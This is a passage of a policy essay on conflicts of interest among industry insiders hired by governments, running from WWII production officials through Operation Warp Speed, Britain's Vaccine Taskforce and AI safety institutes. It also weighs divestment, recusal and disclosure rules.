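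Roland (1942) gave a different account in *Guthrie Resignation Shows Bosses Can't Plan Production*, an article in the Trotskyist newspaper *The Militant*. Roland called Guthrie a "former sewing machine monopolist" and reported that a couple of his assistants had resigned too. In this version Guthrie had no quarrel with his superiors and was protesting against textile mill owners and leather-goods makers who refused to cooperate. That is hard to reconcile with the charges about dollar-a-year men that the Truman Committee examined. But Roland had noticed a problem that people arguing over officials tended to overlook. If factory owners were resisting conversion anyway, replacing the men in Washington might not have speeded it up very much.

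The Truman Committee, like the WPB's own economists, largely accepted Guthrie's complaint but considered the bias unconscious. In a short companion report, it described changes it thought the WPB needed for conversion to succeed.

It isn't obvious whether stopping refrigerator production would have hurt General Electric financially. The company could expect enormous war orders, and if all its rivals stopped making refrigerators too, it would lose no customers to them. A company that stopped alone would lose customers, so each manufacturer had a reason to wait for the others, and an official who listened sympathetically to each in turn would have delayed them all. An executive with no shares and no company salary could have made the same mistake, because every request for a few more weeks sounded reasonable to someone who had run a factory.

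An investigator could in principle have compared how quickly the WPB's many branches cut civilian production. If men on company pay were slower than salaried officials from the same trades, that would have suggested that the pay influenced them. Their business outlook would have been the likelier influence if executives were slow to cut production in their own industries but quick to cut it in others. Guthrie's conduct already suggests that a business career did not by itself determine how an official acted, if Roland was right that Guthrie had one.

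### Unpaid officials in the 1950s

During the Korean War, the government again used unpaid executives, now called WOCs, for "without compensation". In October 1953, three months after the armistice, the Commerce Department set up the Business and Defense Services Administration to run the remaining controls on scarce materials and prepare for another mobilisation. Companies lent it executives, usually for a few months, and each normally headed the division for the industry he came from.

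The House Judiciary Committee's *WOC's and Government Advisory Groups* (1955) contains six days of hearings on these men, which the committee's antitrust subcommittee held in July and August 1955. Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat and longtime critic of monopoly, led the inquiry. In an interim report the next year, the subcommittee concluded that the arrangement amounted to a "virtual abdication of administrative responsibility". It found that Commerce officials were in many cases automatically approving decisions that businessmen had already made outside the government.

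This finding is more damaging than the one in the Guthrie affair, because the country had been at peace for two years and nobody could plead an emergency. In 1942, an executive who handled his own industry's business could say there was no time to find anyone else. By then, however, the practice was part of the department's ordinary structure.

But the subcommittee described who made the decisions, and it is much harder to know how differently other people would have decided. Automatic approval is alarming if the proposals were bad, but routine proposals could be approved that way without harm. To tell, an investigator would have needed to take a particular decision, such as which companies got a scarce alloy, and ask what a disinterested expert would have done.

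George Rhodes, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, made a more specific allegation while the hearings were still going on. In a report to his constituents, printed in the Congressional Record for 2 August 1955, he wrote of dollar-a-year men "actually negotiating defense contracts with their own companies". He also mentioned a Pentagon official who made decisions on oil policy while drawing two salaries, one of them from an oil company where he was a vice-president. If true, these would be clear cases of officials having a financial stake in a company while making decisions that affected it, and the Lever Act had made it a crime in 1917 to negotiate contracts in this way. But Rhodes named nobody, and he was a political opponent of the administration reporting to his voters.

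### Officials whose decisions can be counted

Some of the best evidence on financial interests comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011 with their financial interests.

Members whose only tie was to the company that made the drug had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member with that tie would have a chance of about 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times those of members with no ties, which on the same assumption means a chance of 83%.

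Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with no ties. This counts against the idea that close contact with an industry makes experts lenient, because people who advise several drug companies have at least as much contact as people who advise one. The competing ties may cancel out. A government choosing between vaccines might therefore be safer hiring a consultant to five drug companies than an employee of one.

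The figures probably overstate the effect of payments, however, because companies are likely to choose advisers who already think well of their products. Some of these doctors would have voted for the drug without being paid.

Patent examiners provide evidence on how officials treat their future employers. Many leave the US patent office for law firms that apply for patents for clients. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched examiners' decisions with their later careers. They found that examiners' grant rate was more than a tenth higher for firms that later hired them than it would otherwise have been.

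The examiners were probably influenced by some desire to please a future employer. They were more generous to the law firms that later hired them, and also to other plausible employers that never did. The patents in question went on to receive fewer citations, a common if rough measure of quality. The generosity to other firms and the lower citations are hard to explain if law firms were simply hiring examiners who had come to respect their work.

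In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The researchers measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, the lawyers who went on to private law firms looked tougher than those who did not, although there were some signs of softness among those based in Washington.

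The two results are consistent if employers want different things. A law firm that defends executives wants lawyers who have beaten good opponents, so a tough record helps an official get hired. A patent firm benefits immediately from every patent an examiner grants. Officials hoping for a job seem to be lenient when the employer would see a strict decision as harmful, but not when it would see one as proof of skill.

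Outlook is the hardest of the three causes to measure, because researchers must find out what officials think as well as what they decide. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) tried this with Australian nursing home inspectors. It separated three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' practical problems in meeting the standards, and being reluctant to get tough.

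These attitudes were only weakly related. An inspector could sympathise with an overworked manager and still insist on the rules. Coming from the industry, or wanting to move into it, also had weak effects, and Makkai and Braithwaite did not think they justified stopping staff from moving between the industry and the regulator. But inspectors work under written standards and visit many homes. An executive who decides how much steel his former industry should get has far more discretion, so these findings may not apply to him.

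These studies cover officials who make many fairly small decisions. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) examines senior appointments, which are closer to the posts Nelson and Slaoui held. It uses the corporate ties of everyone appointed to a Senate-confirmed post in the US Defense Department under six administrations, and measures how share prices moved when the appointments were announced.

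Shares in the companies that appointees came from rose more than overall market movements would predict, and the rise was larger for top posts. Shares in close competitors did not show the same effect, which suggests that investors expected appointees to help the companies they came from rather than defence contractors in general. Investors may have been wrong, and a company might benefit from an official who understands its products without anyone breaking a rule.

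The vaccine programmes are hard to study as systematically, because a few people made a few very large decisions. The closest thing to a test is whether buyers with different backgrounds chose the same products. In July 2020 Operation Warp Speed agreed to pay up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine from Sanofi and Slaoui's former employer, GlaxoSmithKline. The vaccine was long delayed, and European regulators did not approve it until November 2022.

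The European Union and Britain also bought the vaccine, which makes the purchase less suspicious than it looks in isolation. Both companies were among the largest vaccine makers in the world, so a buyer with no connection to either would have had good reason to want them in a portfolio. Crude favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for the choice. The comparison is weaker evidence about the terms, since an official could pick a sensible supplier and still pay it too much.

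### AI companies and the people who test their models

Research on capture in AI policy has focused mostly on lobbying and the supply of information, and much less on officials hired from AI labs. In an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy to study what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about.

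| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The study reports experts' opinions and does not measure how much any channel changed a policy. Its list is still useful for thinking about the AI institutes. Setting the agenda came first, and Irving, for example, had a large say in what AISI investigated. If recruits from the labs choose the questions, dangers that the labs have never studied may get no attention.

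One fear is that companies win by swamping officials with technical material that nobody else can match, a process known as information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using comments that people and organisations had sent to 10 American federal agencies in response to 40 proposals and requests for information on AI. If this was happening, business comments should have been unusually full of evidence.

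In public comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators.

The study kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments, mainly by dropping short ones, about four-fifths of which were written by individuals. It therefore describes the organised part of the debate. It also counts sources without showing that officials read them, and a company that can telephone an official, or that used to employ one, has little need to put its best evidence in a public comment. Finding no favouritism in the use of public comments therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of influence through other channels.

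Researchers also disagree about which outcome would count as capture. The experts in the 2024 interviews mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, instead argues that when lawmakers rush to write special rules for a new technology, the largest companies shape them and smaller competitors bear the burden. He recommends relying on general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence, and writing few new rules.

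Both could be right about different companies at different times. Neither a lenient decision nor a strict one is therefore automatically evidence of capture. If a former lab employee recommended costly safety tests for every powerful model, this might protect the public and might also suit a former employer that could easily afford them. To judge whether the tests protected the public, outsiders would have to ask whether they caught real dangers.

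Critics have raised this problem about the AI safety institutes since the institutes were new. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and reports a concern that their close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

As of December 2026, nobody has shown that any published test result from AISI or CAISI favoured a former employer of its staff. Several results have been unflattering. When the two bodies jointly tested a Claude model in 2024, the American testers usually got past the built-in safeguards they examined. AISI has also found vulnerabilities in a model from OpenAI, where Irving and Leung used to work.

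However, a lab is likely to welcome strictness in finding vulnerabilities, because it can fix them before customers or criminals find them. A tester who wants a job at a lab has good reason to find as many as possible, much as an SEC lawyer has reason to win hard cases. Judging a model too dangerous to release would be more awkward, because it would cost the company money. Leniency in that judgement would be worth far more to the company than leniency about vulnerabilities.

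The lack of any proven case is only weak evidence that there has been no bias, because even a substantial bias would be hard to detect in so few cases. Suppose that testers with no ties to a company would pass its models 50% of the time, and that former employees would pass them 60% of the time. A researcher would need about 390 judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A patent office can quickly supply that many. The institutes have tested far fewer models, and they don't normally issue a simple pass or fail. The administration has also banned the publication of CAISI's assessments, which leaves even less evidence from the United States.

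Results can also favour an industry for reasons unrelated to anyone's career. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones, and found that the Chinese models performed worse and were much less secure. The findings may well have been accurate, but the Trump administration had asked for assessments of Chinese models, and CAISI belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business. CAISI would have had the same instructions if all its staff had been academics.

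An institute could look for bias among its own testers without waiting for hundreds of models. Two teams, one with a lab's former employees and one without, could score the same answers from several companies' models with the names removed. Each model gives thousands of answers, so there would soon be enough to compare how strictly the teams score. However, someone who had helped to train a model might still recognise its style. The test would work best for narrow questions, such as whether an answer gives real help to someone building a weapon. It would not show whether former lab staff had chosen the right questions to ask.

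## Do divestment, recusal and disclosure work?

Because bias is hard to detect afterwards, governments usually try to deal with its causes before an insider starts work. They may tell a new official to sell a conflicting stake, stand aside from decisions that affect it, or declare it. How much they ask depends heavily on the legal form of the appointment.

Two criminal statutes set the main limits for American officials. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive branch employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, an outside employer and any firm with which the official is negotiating for a job. Section 209, the modern form of the 1917 ban, forbids private pay for government work. Senior employees must also declare their holdings publicly.

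Section 208 also binds special government employees, who are exempt from section 209 and normally serve no more than 130 days in a year. David Sacks, a technology investor, advised President Trump on AI as a special government employee until he used up his days in March 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Neither statute covers an ordinary contractor, whose duties depend on the contract.

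### Moncef Slaoui

According to ProPublica, Slaoui refused to lead the scientific side of Operation Warp Speed if he had to follow the rules for officials. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore hired him as a contractor, through a contract between the National Institutes of Health and a consulting firm, Advanced Decision Vectors. HHS had told Congress that he would work for $1. The contract, which HHS released to NPR for *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges*, listed $1,000, but the department said he never intended to bill for it.

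Moncef Slaoui had been on Moderna's board and held options on 137,168 of its shares. KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed's Quest to Defeat COVID* puts their value at about $7 million on 14 May 2020, the day before Trump announced his appointment to the programme. On 18 May Moderna reported encouraging results from an early trial, and the value rose to $9.1 million. HHS said he sold on 20 May, when the options would have been worth about $8 million, though ProPublica puts the sale at $12 million. He promised to donate any gain in their value since the evening of 14 May to cancer research, which would be about $1 million on KFF Health News' figures.

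Moderna had awarded Slaoui another 18,270 options in late April, 13 days after the company received roughly half a billion dollars of federal money. He said that HHS first offered him the job on 6 May, and that he lost these options when he left the board.

He kept about $10 million of shares in GlaxoSmithKline, where he had worked for three decades. "I won't leave those shares because that's my retirement," he said. Under the contract, he would give NIH any gain beyond the rise in an index of drug-company shares during his service. If his shares rose by 20% and the index by 15%, for example, he would make $2 million, keep $1.5 million and give NIH $500,000. The index separated GlaxoSmithKline's own success from the general movement of drug shares, but a successful vaccine programme might lift the whole industry, and he would keep that part of the gain.

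He could also delay the donation until both he and his wife had died. He was 61 and she was 50. If he owed $500,000 and the money fell due in 35 years, about $90,000 invested at 5% a year would cover it. Democrats on the House committee that obtained these terms called the promise "toothless".

Lawyers disagreed about the contract. Franklin Turner, a government contracting lawyer, told NPR that its protections were standard and that hiring a consultant was probably quicker than taking Slaoui through the ethics process for employees. Jacob Frenkel, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, called the contract "a poorly drafted agreement" and thought it should have stopped advisers from exercising share options while they worked for the government.

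HHS defended the arrangement partly by arguing that Slaoui only advised. A board that included the health and defence secretaries met weekly and approved every investment. Slaoui told an interviewer that he was not a decision-maker but had "significant influence". He said he had always kept to the highest ethical standards and that the department's career ethics officers had cleared him. He also said it hurt him that anyone thought he had taken the job to enrich himself or his former colleagues.

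The chief adviser's critics thought his contract existed to get round the law. *Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal Obtain and Release Troubling New Information* (2020), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, contains their demand that HHS make him an official and that he resolve his conflicts fully. They could argue this without showing that he had favoured anyone, because if he could avoid the rules by having a consulting firm handle his contract, so could anyone else the government badly wanted.

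### Two British chairs

Kate Bingham was a managing partner of SV Health Investors, a venture capital firm that builds and funds biotech companies. In her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she described a detailed check before ministers confirmed her as chair of the Vaccine Taskforce. Karen Perry, an official at the health department, examined her work for companies and for the firm's funds, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. Bingham also made a declaration to the business department and kept it up to date. She left several boards and committees, partly to free her time, but stayed a partner in the firm.

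The main restriction applied to the firm. None of its funds could invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was at the taskforce. The firm also managed a publicly traded trust, which stopped buying and selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for a year after she left. This kept anyone at the firm from trading on what she had learned. It didn't remove an interest in any vaccine shares the trust already owned, because their value could still rise or fall.

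Investors judged the trust against an index in which vaccine companies were a large part. If these companies had made up a tenth of the index and doubled in price, a fund that owned none of them would have fallen ten percentage points behind. Bingham said the trust could not adjust its holdings to match the index. The trust's investors therefore bore much of the risk of her appointment, although they had no part in it.

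Critics also objected to how she got the job. Ministers had not held an open competition, her husband was a Treasury minister, and she had known Boris Johnson, the prime minister, since university. Her mother's cousin was married to Johnson's sister. Bingham replied in her statement that Whitehall had considered a broad list of names, that she and Johnson were not very close and that she had never been political. Rules on shareholdings could not have addressed the complaint that ministers had favoured her, because they are meant to stop an appointee from favouring a company.

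Ian Hogarth's position was closer to Slaoui's, because he owned shares in companies that his new organisation would study. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out what he agreed with the department's permanent secretary in June 2023, when he became chair of what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). His investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI conflicted directly with the work. He sold his shares in the first three and in Faculty, an AI company that the department did not consider a conflict. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged not to gain from them personally.

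The agreement fixed what he would receive for the assets at their June 2023 value, whatever they later sold for. Anthropic's value has risen many times over since 2023, so he gave up the chance of a very large gain. He also promised to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and not to share confidential information.

Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies that the institute covers directly. An exception allows him a small, passive interest in such companies through a collective fund. The permanent secretary also decided that his other investments were outside the institute's scope. That judgement matters as much as the sales, because an AI institute's scope can grow quickly to include investments that looked irrelevant in 2023.

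### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Burns had worked at Anthropic since December 2024 when the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI, the American testing centre, in April 2026. People familiar with the matter told Mitchell that the department had picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in onboarding, and a department official said it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk repeated a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic was the reason, but they are compatible on timing, since Burns may well still have been in onboarding four days into the job.

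CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and in June the Commerce Department put export controls on the newest of them for about two weeks. A director who had left Anthropic that spring would have had a conflict of interest, and would probably have had to recuse themselves from one of the centre's most important cases of the year.

But the department did not publicly give this as its reason, and politics explains the episode better. Burns listed the job on his LinkedIn profile, so the department could have raised the conflict before choosing him. The administration was also in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. In March, the White House had named Mark Zuckerberg, who still ran Meta, to the president's council of science advisers.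 A seat on an advisory council carries much less power than CAISI's directorship, but a government worried mainly about ties to AI companies would surely have worried about Zuckerberg's appointment too.

Fall, the replacement, had no such tie. He had come from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. Rozen of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason, but one of its officials told Axios, which published *Scoop* (2026), that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department had not said so in April, when it called him the next director. Khanna, the congressman, cited reports that the White House had forced out both men, and he asked the Commerce Secretary to justify it. Choosing someone with no recent career at an AI company did not give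 CAISI stable leadership.

| | Slaoui | Bingham | Hogarth | Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake or tie | Moderna options, GlaxoSmithKline shares, board seats | Partnership in a biotech investment firm, board seats | Shares in AI companies | Recent job at Anthropic |
| Gave up | Moderna options and board seats | Board seats; her firm froze its vaccine trades | Shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty | The job |
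| Kept | About $10 million in GlaxoSmithKline | The partnership | Stability AI shares, without personal gain; a partnership at Plural | The department gave no details |
| Who checked | HHS ethics officers | A health department official and the Cabinet Office | The permanent secretary | The White House, by press accounts |
| Public record | The contract, five months later | Her evidence to the Covid inquiry | An official register | Press reports and brief statements |
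| Main cost | A long public dispute | Risk to the trust's investors | Any gain after June 2023 | CAISI lost a technically expert director |

### What a sale can and cannot remove

Selling a stake matters most when an official's decisions could greatly change its price. By this measure, the Moderna stake that Slaoui sold posed a greater risk than the GlaxoSmithKline stake he kept. Moderna had no product on the market in May 2020, and one announcement added about $2 million to the value of his options within days. GlaxoSmithKline was much larger, worth roughly $100 billion, so his $10 million stake was about one ten-thousandth of the company, and an extra $100 million of profit would have been worth only about $10,000 to him.

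This defence is better than the one HHS gave, but it is not conclusive. Investors might have valued a successful vaccine at far more than its immediate profit. People deciding whether to trust the programme were also likely to hear that its chief adviser owned $10 million of a vaccine maker's shares, and few would have worked out how small a part of the company that was. And if he stood to gain so little from the programme through his shares, he could have moved his retirement savings elsewhere without losing much.

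The timing of a sale also matters, because an official may help raise a company's value before selling. Hogarth's fixed price dealt with this directly. Slaoui's promise to give away his later gains on Moderna had the same aim, but it depended on a donation that outsiders could not check. HHS declined to provide documents confirming the sale. Slaoui had left Moderna's board five days before the date HHS gave for the sale, so securities law did not require him to report it.

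Divestment does not change what officials learned in an industry or where they hope to work next. The study of patent examiners described earlier suggests that the hope of a job can influence an official's decisions even when the official owns no shares in the employer. Section 208 covers a future employer only once negotiations have begun or an arrangement exists, and an official can help a company for years before either happens. Bingham's terms went a little further than the others, because the freeze on her firm's vaccine trades lasted for a year after she left. A similar delay before officials could join companies they had dealt with would reduce the temptation to help those companies, but it would also make the government job less attractive.

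### Standing aside when there are few firms

An official with a tie to one company can stand aside fairly easily if the industry has many others. In a small industry, the same official may have to miss most of the work.

| Companies in the industry | Decisions missed with a tie to one | Decisions missed with ties to two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 28% |
| 5 | 60% | 90% |

With 20 companies, an official recused from decisions involving one of them could still work on 85% of all decisions. With five companies, recusal would exclude the official from most decisions. An official tied to one company could work on 40% of all decisions, and an official tied to two could work on only 10%.

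Even these figures depend on the assumption that decisions are separate. Slaoui's task was to build a set of vaccines that complemented one another, so a choice about Pfizer or Moderna could affect how much the government still needed from GlaxoSmithKline. If he had recused himself only from decisions on GlaxoSmithKline's own contract, he could still have influenced its chances indirectly, but recusing himself from everything connected with the company would have left him with almost no work to do.

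Hogarth's promise to recuse himself covered purchasing. That rule suits a department that buys software, but the AISI decisions that matter most to a lab are what to test and how to report the results. Selling his Anthropic shares protected those decisions far better than recusal from purchasing could. If he had kept the shares and recused himself from all work on Anthropic, he could hardly have chaired an institute that tests Anthropic's models and compares them with its rivals'.

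Recusal is more useful further down an organisation, where a manager can give the work to someone else. A chemist who owns shares in one vaccine maker can check another company's factory. An AI tester can work on other labs' models, as long as the institute has enough other people who understand the lab the tester has to avoid. Recusal makes a large institute slightly less flexible, but it might leave a team of ten without its only expert.

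### Disclosure needs someone who can act

Slaoui disclosed his holdings to HHS, which had accepted his terms because it wanted to hire him. Disclosure to anyone else was slow. Warren and her colleagues wrote to the department in June 2020, and it gave them some details on 30 July, around the time Warp Speed made its deal with GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi. In September a House committee released records showing that his donation could wait until after his death. The full contract came out at the end of October, after the government had placed its main vaccine orders.

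The same House records show that two other advisers, William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan, owned shares in Pfizer, which had a government order worth almost $2 billion. HHS had certified that the companies its advisers had invested in were not working on Covid-19 products. James Clyburn, the committee's chairman, wrote that the certifications appeared to be inaccurate. They were clearly wrong about Pfizer, whose Covid-19 vaccine was widely known that autumn.

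A later dispute over Lonza, a Swiss company that was helping to make Moderna's vaccine, shows why complete records are useful. Slaoui had also been on Lonza's board, and ProPublica reported, based on the House records, that he had kept shares in the company. But HHS wrote to Clyburn that Slaoui had left the board before receiving any. A dated list of what he owned on his first day would have shown whether he held Lonza shares.

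Disclosure helped outsiders find out what HHS had allowed but gave them no power to change it. Clyburn could threaten the consulting firm with a subpoena. Warren could ask for investigations and propose the CORE Act, which would have made such advisers file public financial reports. Neither could rewrite Slaoui's contract or remove him. A declaration is more likely to change something if it goes to an official who can refuse the appointment and the public sees it before the recruit makes any important decision.

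Britain's register for Hogarth is clearer than anything HHS published about Slaoui. It lists the companies he left, the shares he kept and the decisions he must avoid. But it gives no amounts and does not name the buyers, so the public cannot tell how much money was at stake. What the permanent secretary had already required of Hogarth may matter more than the register itself, because disclosure alone would have let the chair of an AI institute keep his stake in Anthropic.

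### The Tech Force

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, a programme to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for up to two years. Most would be early-career software engineers and data scientists. Technology companies would also lend experienced managers, who would take leave to become full-time federal employees and could later return to their old jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). The government would pay recruits between $150,000 and $200,000 a year, and the managers would not have to sell their shares.

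Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are shares that arrive in instalments if the person stays employed. Someone on leave to work in government is still employed, so the shares would keep arriving. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the Tech Force, asked the Justice Department whether receiving them would break the ban on private pay.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that it generally would not. Its central test is whether there is "an intentional, direct link" between the private payment and the government work. In OPM's example, a company had awarded the shares in December 2024 under its normal pay policy, well before it nominated the employee. The shares therefore rewarded earlier work and encouraged the employee to stay with the company. The answer could change if the company gave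 someone a special award shortly before or after nominating them, or treated staff in government better than staff on other kinds of leave.

The sums could still be large. In the example, the employee receives shares in equal quarterly instalments over three years and spends the second year in government. If the original award was worth $600,000, the employee would start the government job with $400,000 of shares still to come. They would receive $200,000 of those shares during that year, as much as the highest government salary on offer. The value of all the remaining shares would depend on how well the company did.

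This comes close to the arrangement Donald Nelson defended in 1942, although the government now pays a proper salary. Truman wanted executives to take government pay and cut their financial ties. The Tech Force meets only the first demand. A company also knows that its manager will probably come back, and OPM asks the partner companies to help create paths into the private sector for other recruits when they finish.

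The main protection is recusal, but the Justice Department largely assumed, at OPM's request, that recruits would stand aside from any matter affecting their own company. OPM also said that recruits would work on specific technology projects and would not make policy. Its director, Scott Kupor, told Fortune (2026) that it would keep them out of purchasing decisions. The opinion was based on a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customer, and it did not address start-ups because their pay is less standardised. It therefore gives less certainty to recruits from privately owned partner companies, which at the time included OpenAI.

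Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, doubted that recusal would be practical. He said an AI adviser who owned AI shares "would have been a no-go" under Bush, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The difficulty depends on the job. A manager from Microsoft who repairs a tax agency's old database may rarely need to stand aside, but one who advises the agency on which AI system to use would have a conflict as soon as Microsoft or one of its partners or competitors offered a product.

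The treatment of Burns also looks odd compared with that of Tech Force managers. In March 2026 the administration won approval to employ people who still worked for AI companies and expected shares from them, yet in April it dropped Burns, who had left one. CAISI's director has far more influence over the labs than a Tech Force manager, which could justify a stricter rule, but such a rule would normally start by asking the director to sell shares or stand aside from particular cases.

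### Who stays away

President Kennedy warned in 1961 that badly designed ethics laws could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruitment. HHS argued this more strongly about Warp Speed when one of its senior officials, Sarah Arbes, told Clyburn that it was "virtually impossible" to find qualified people with no financial interest in companies making vaccines or other medical products. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, wrote that nearly anyone the government would want from a technology company is still due to receive shares, and that making recruits give them up would be "unworkable".

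Arbes was probably right about finding people with no financial interests, but conflict rules only require the government to deal with the interests that recruits have. Bingham left her boards and accepted a costly restriction on her firm, and Hogarth sold shares in one of the world's most promising AI companies. Both still took the job. We can't tell from these two cases how many others declined, and neither Bingham nor Hogarth had to give up a salary that paid for a family's home.

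Shares that have not yet vested are harder to deal with than shares someone already owns. An engineer can sell owned shares and keep the money, but would lose unvested shares by resigning. Kupor's objection is therefore stronger than Slaoui's. A government could meet it by letting the company pay a fixed sum for the unvested shares before the recruit starts, based on the share price that day. The recruit would keep the value of past work but would no longer gain if the company's shares went up. The Justice Department would have to approve the terms, since it has been cautious about special payments to people entering government. Some companies would also refuse to pay staff who might not come back.

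The need for outsiders also depends on whom the government already employs. Nextgov/FCW reported that the administration had pushed out more than 20,000 technologists in 2025, before it set up the Tech Force. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why it was replacing them with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer". A government that dismisses its own experts has a weaker case that it must relax its rules to find new ones, although some of those who left would not have had the skills the Tech Force wants.

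Slaoui's case gives some idea of what stricter rules would have cost. If he had originally paid nothing for his GlaxoSmithKline shares, the federal tax on selling $10 million of them would have been about $2.4 million. Regular federal employees can postpone that tax if the government requires the sale and they put the money into government bonds or approved diversified funds. Slaoui could not, because he was a contractor, the same status that let him keep the shares. If he really was indispensable, the government could have found a way to cover the tax, which would have been about one five-thousandth of Warp Speed's budget of roughly $12 billion.

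Slaoui and Hogarth at least knew the terms of their appointments. A researcher thinking of leaving a lab for CAISI can work out what it would cost to sell shares or wait a year before going back. After April 2026, the researcher also has to consider that their old job could lead to them losing the new one within days, and that no sale or promise would prevent this. That uncertainty may deter more good candidates than a strict rule would.

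## Is judging an industry different from buying from it?

Besides using divestment and recusal to limit what an insider can gain, a government can limit what an insider decides by leaving some of the power with another body. Donald Nelson did this at the War Production Board (WPB), and so did both vaccine programmes. Insiders seem to have done the least harm where someone else signed the contracts or approved the product. If this division of power is the reason, their record is less reassuring for the AI institutes, where former lab staff do the judging themselves.

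### What Nelson gave away

Many people urged Nelson to move contracting power from the Army and the Navy to an independent buying organisation. He told the Truman Committee that he had not considered this for even five minutes, because of the criticism his executives would have attracted. He said he had been "overzealous" in keeping that power with the Army and Navy. He also thought a reorganisation would slow war production, which had already reached $2.2 billion a month by January 1942.

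The complaints changed along with the executives' powers. At the Office of Production Management, the Truman Committee had objected that dollar-a-year men approved every important contract. At the WPB, critics mainly accused them of being slow to stop civilian production, which was still their decision. This fits the theory that insiders' power matters more than their presence. It also means that Nelson had only shifted the problem from contracts to civilian production.

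Moving the contracts did not help small companies much either. Army and Navy officers still placed too many orders with large corporations, which the committee had blamed on executives from those corporations. The officers may have shared the executives' prejudice, or large companies may have been easier to deal with in a hurry. The services had also brought civilian manufacturing experts into their own buying offices, so Nelson's separation of businessmen from buyers was never complete.

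The division also made the programme harder to coordinate. Nelson let a joint Army and Navy board issue priority ratings for military orders. The ratings soon covered far more metal than was available, so a factory with a high rating might still find nothing to buy. The WPB's executives had to share out materials among contracts they had not approved and could not easily cancel.

### Who checked the vaccine buyers

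In Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, Bingham set the strategy, civil servants negotiated the contracts and ministers approved them. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, then decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective. In practice, the roles were less clearly separated. The National Audit Office found that Bingham reported to the prime minister, not to either of the departments involved. The government did not settle the exact responsibilities of the official accountable for the taskforce's performance until November 2020, after it had signed most of the first five contracts. By December, 38 people in the taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest, about one person for every five full-time posts.

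Ministers were a much weaker check than the regulator, the MHRA, because they relied on the taskforce's own assessment of each vaccine, while the MHRA examined the companies' trial data for itself. Suppose that each of two checks would catch half of all bad choices. Only a quarter of the bad choices get through if the second checker looks at separate evidence, but half get through if the second checker simply trusts the first.

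The contracts made the regulator's independence more important. In four of the first five, the government set no limit on what it might pay if someone successfully sued the company over side effects. A company with that protection has less to lose from a harmful vaccine. Bingham's team had supported such promises to win the deals, so it was badly placed to decide afterwards whether the vaccines were safe.

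The United States divided responsibilities similarly. GAO's *COVID-19 Federal Efforts Accelerate Vaccine and Therapeutic Development* (2020), by Congress's auditors, says the health and defence secretaries jointly chaired Operation Warp Speed's board, while offices in their departments awarded the contracts. Slaoui gave advice, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept the power to authorise vaccines.

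### Why Peter Marks left Warp Speed

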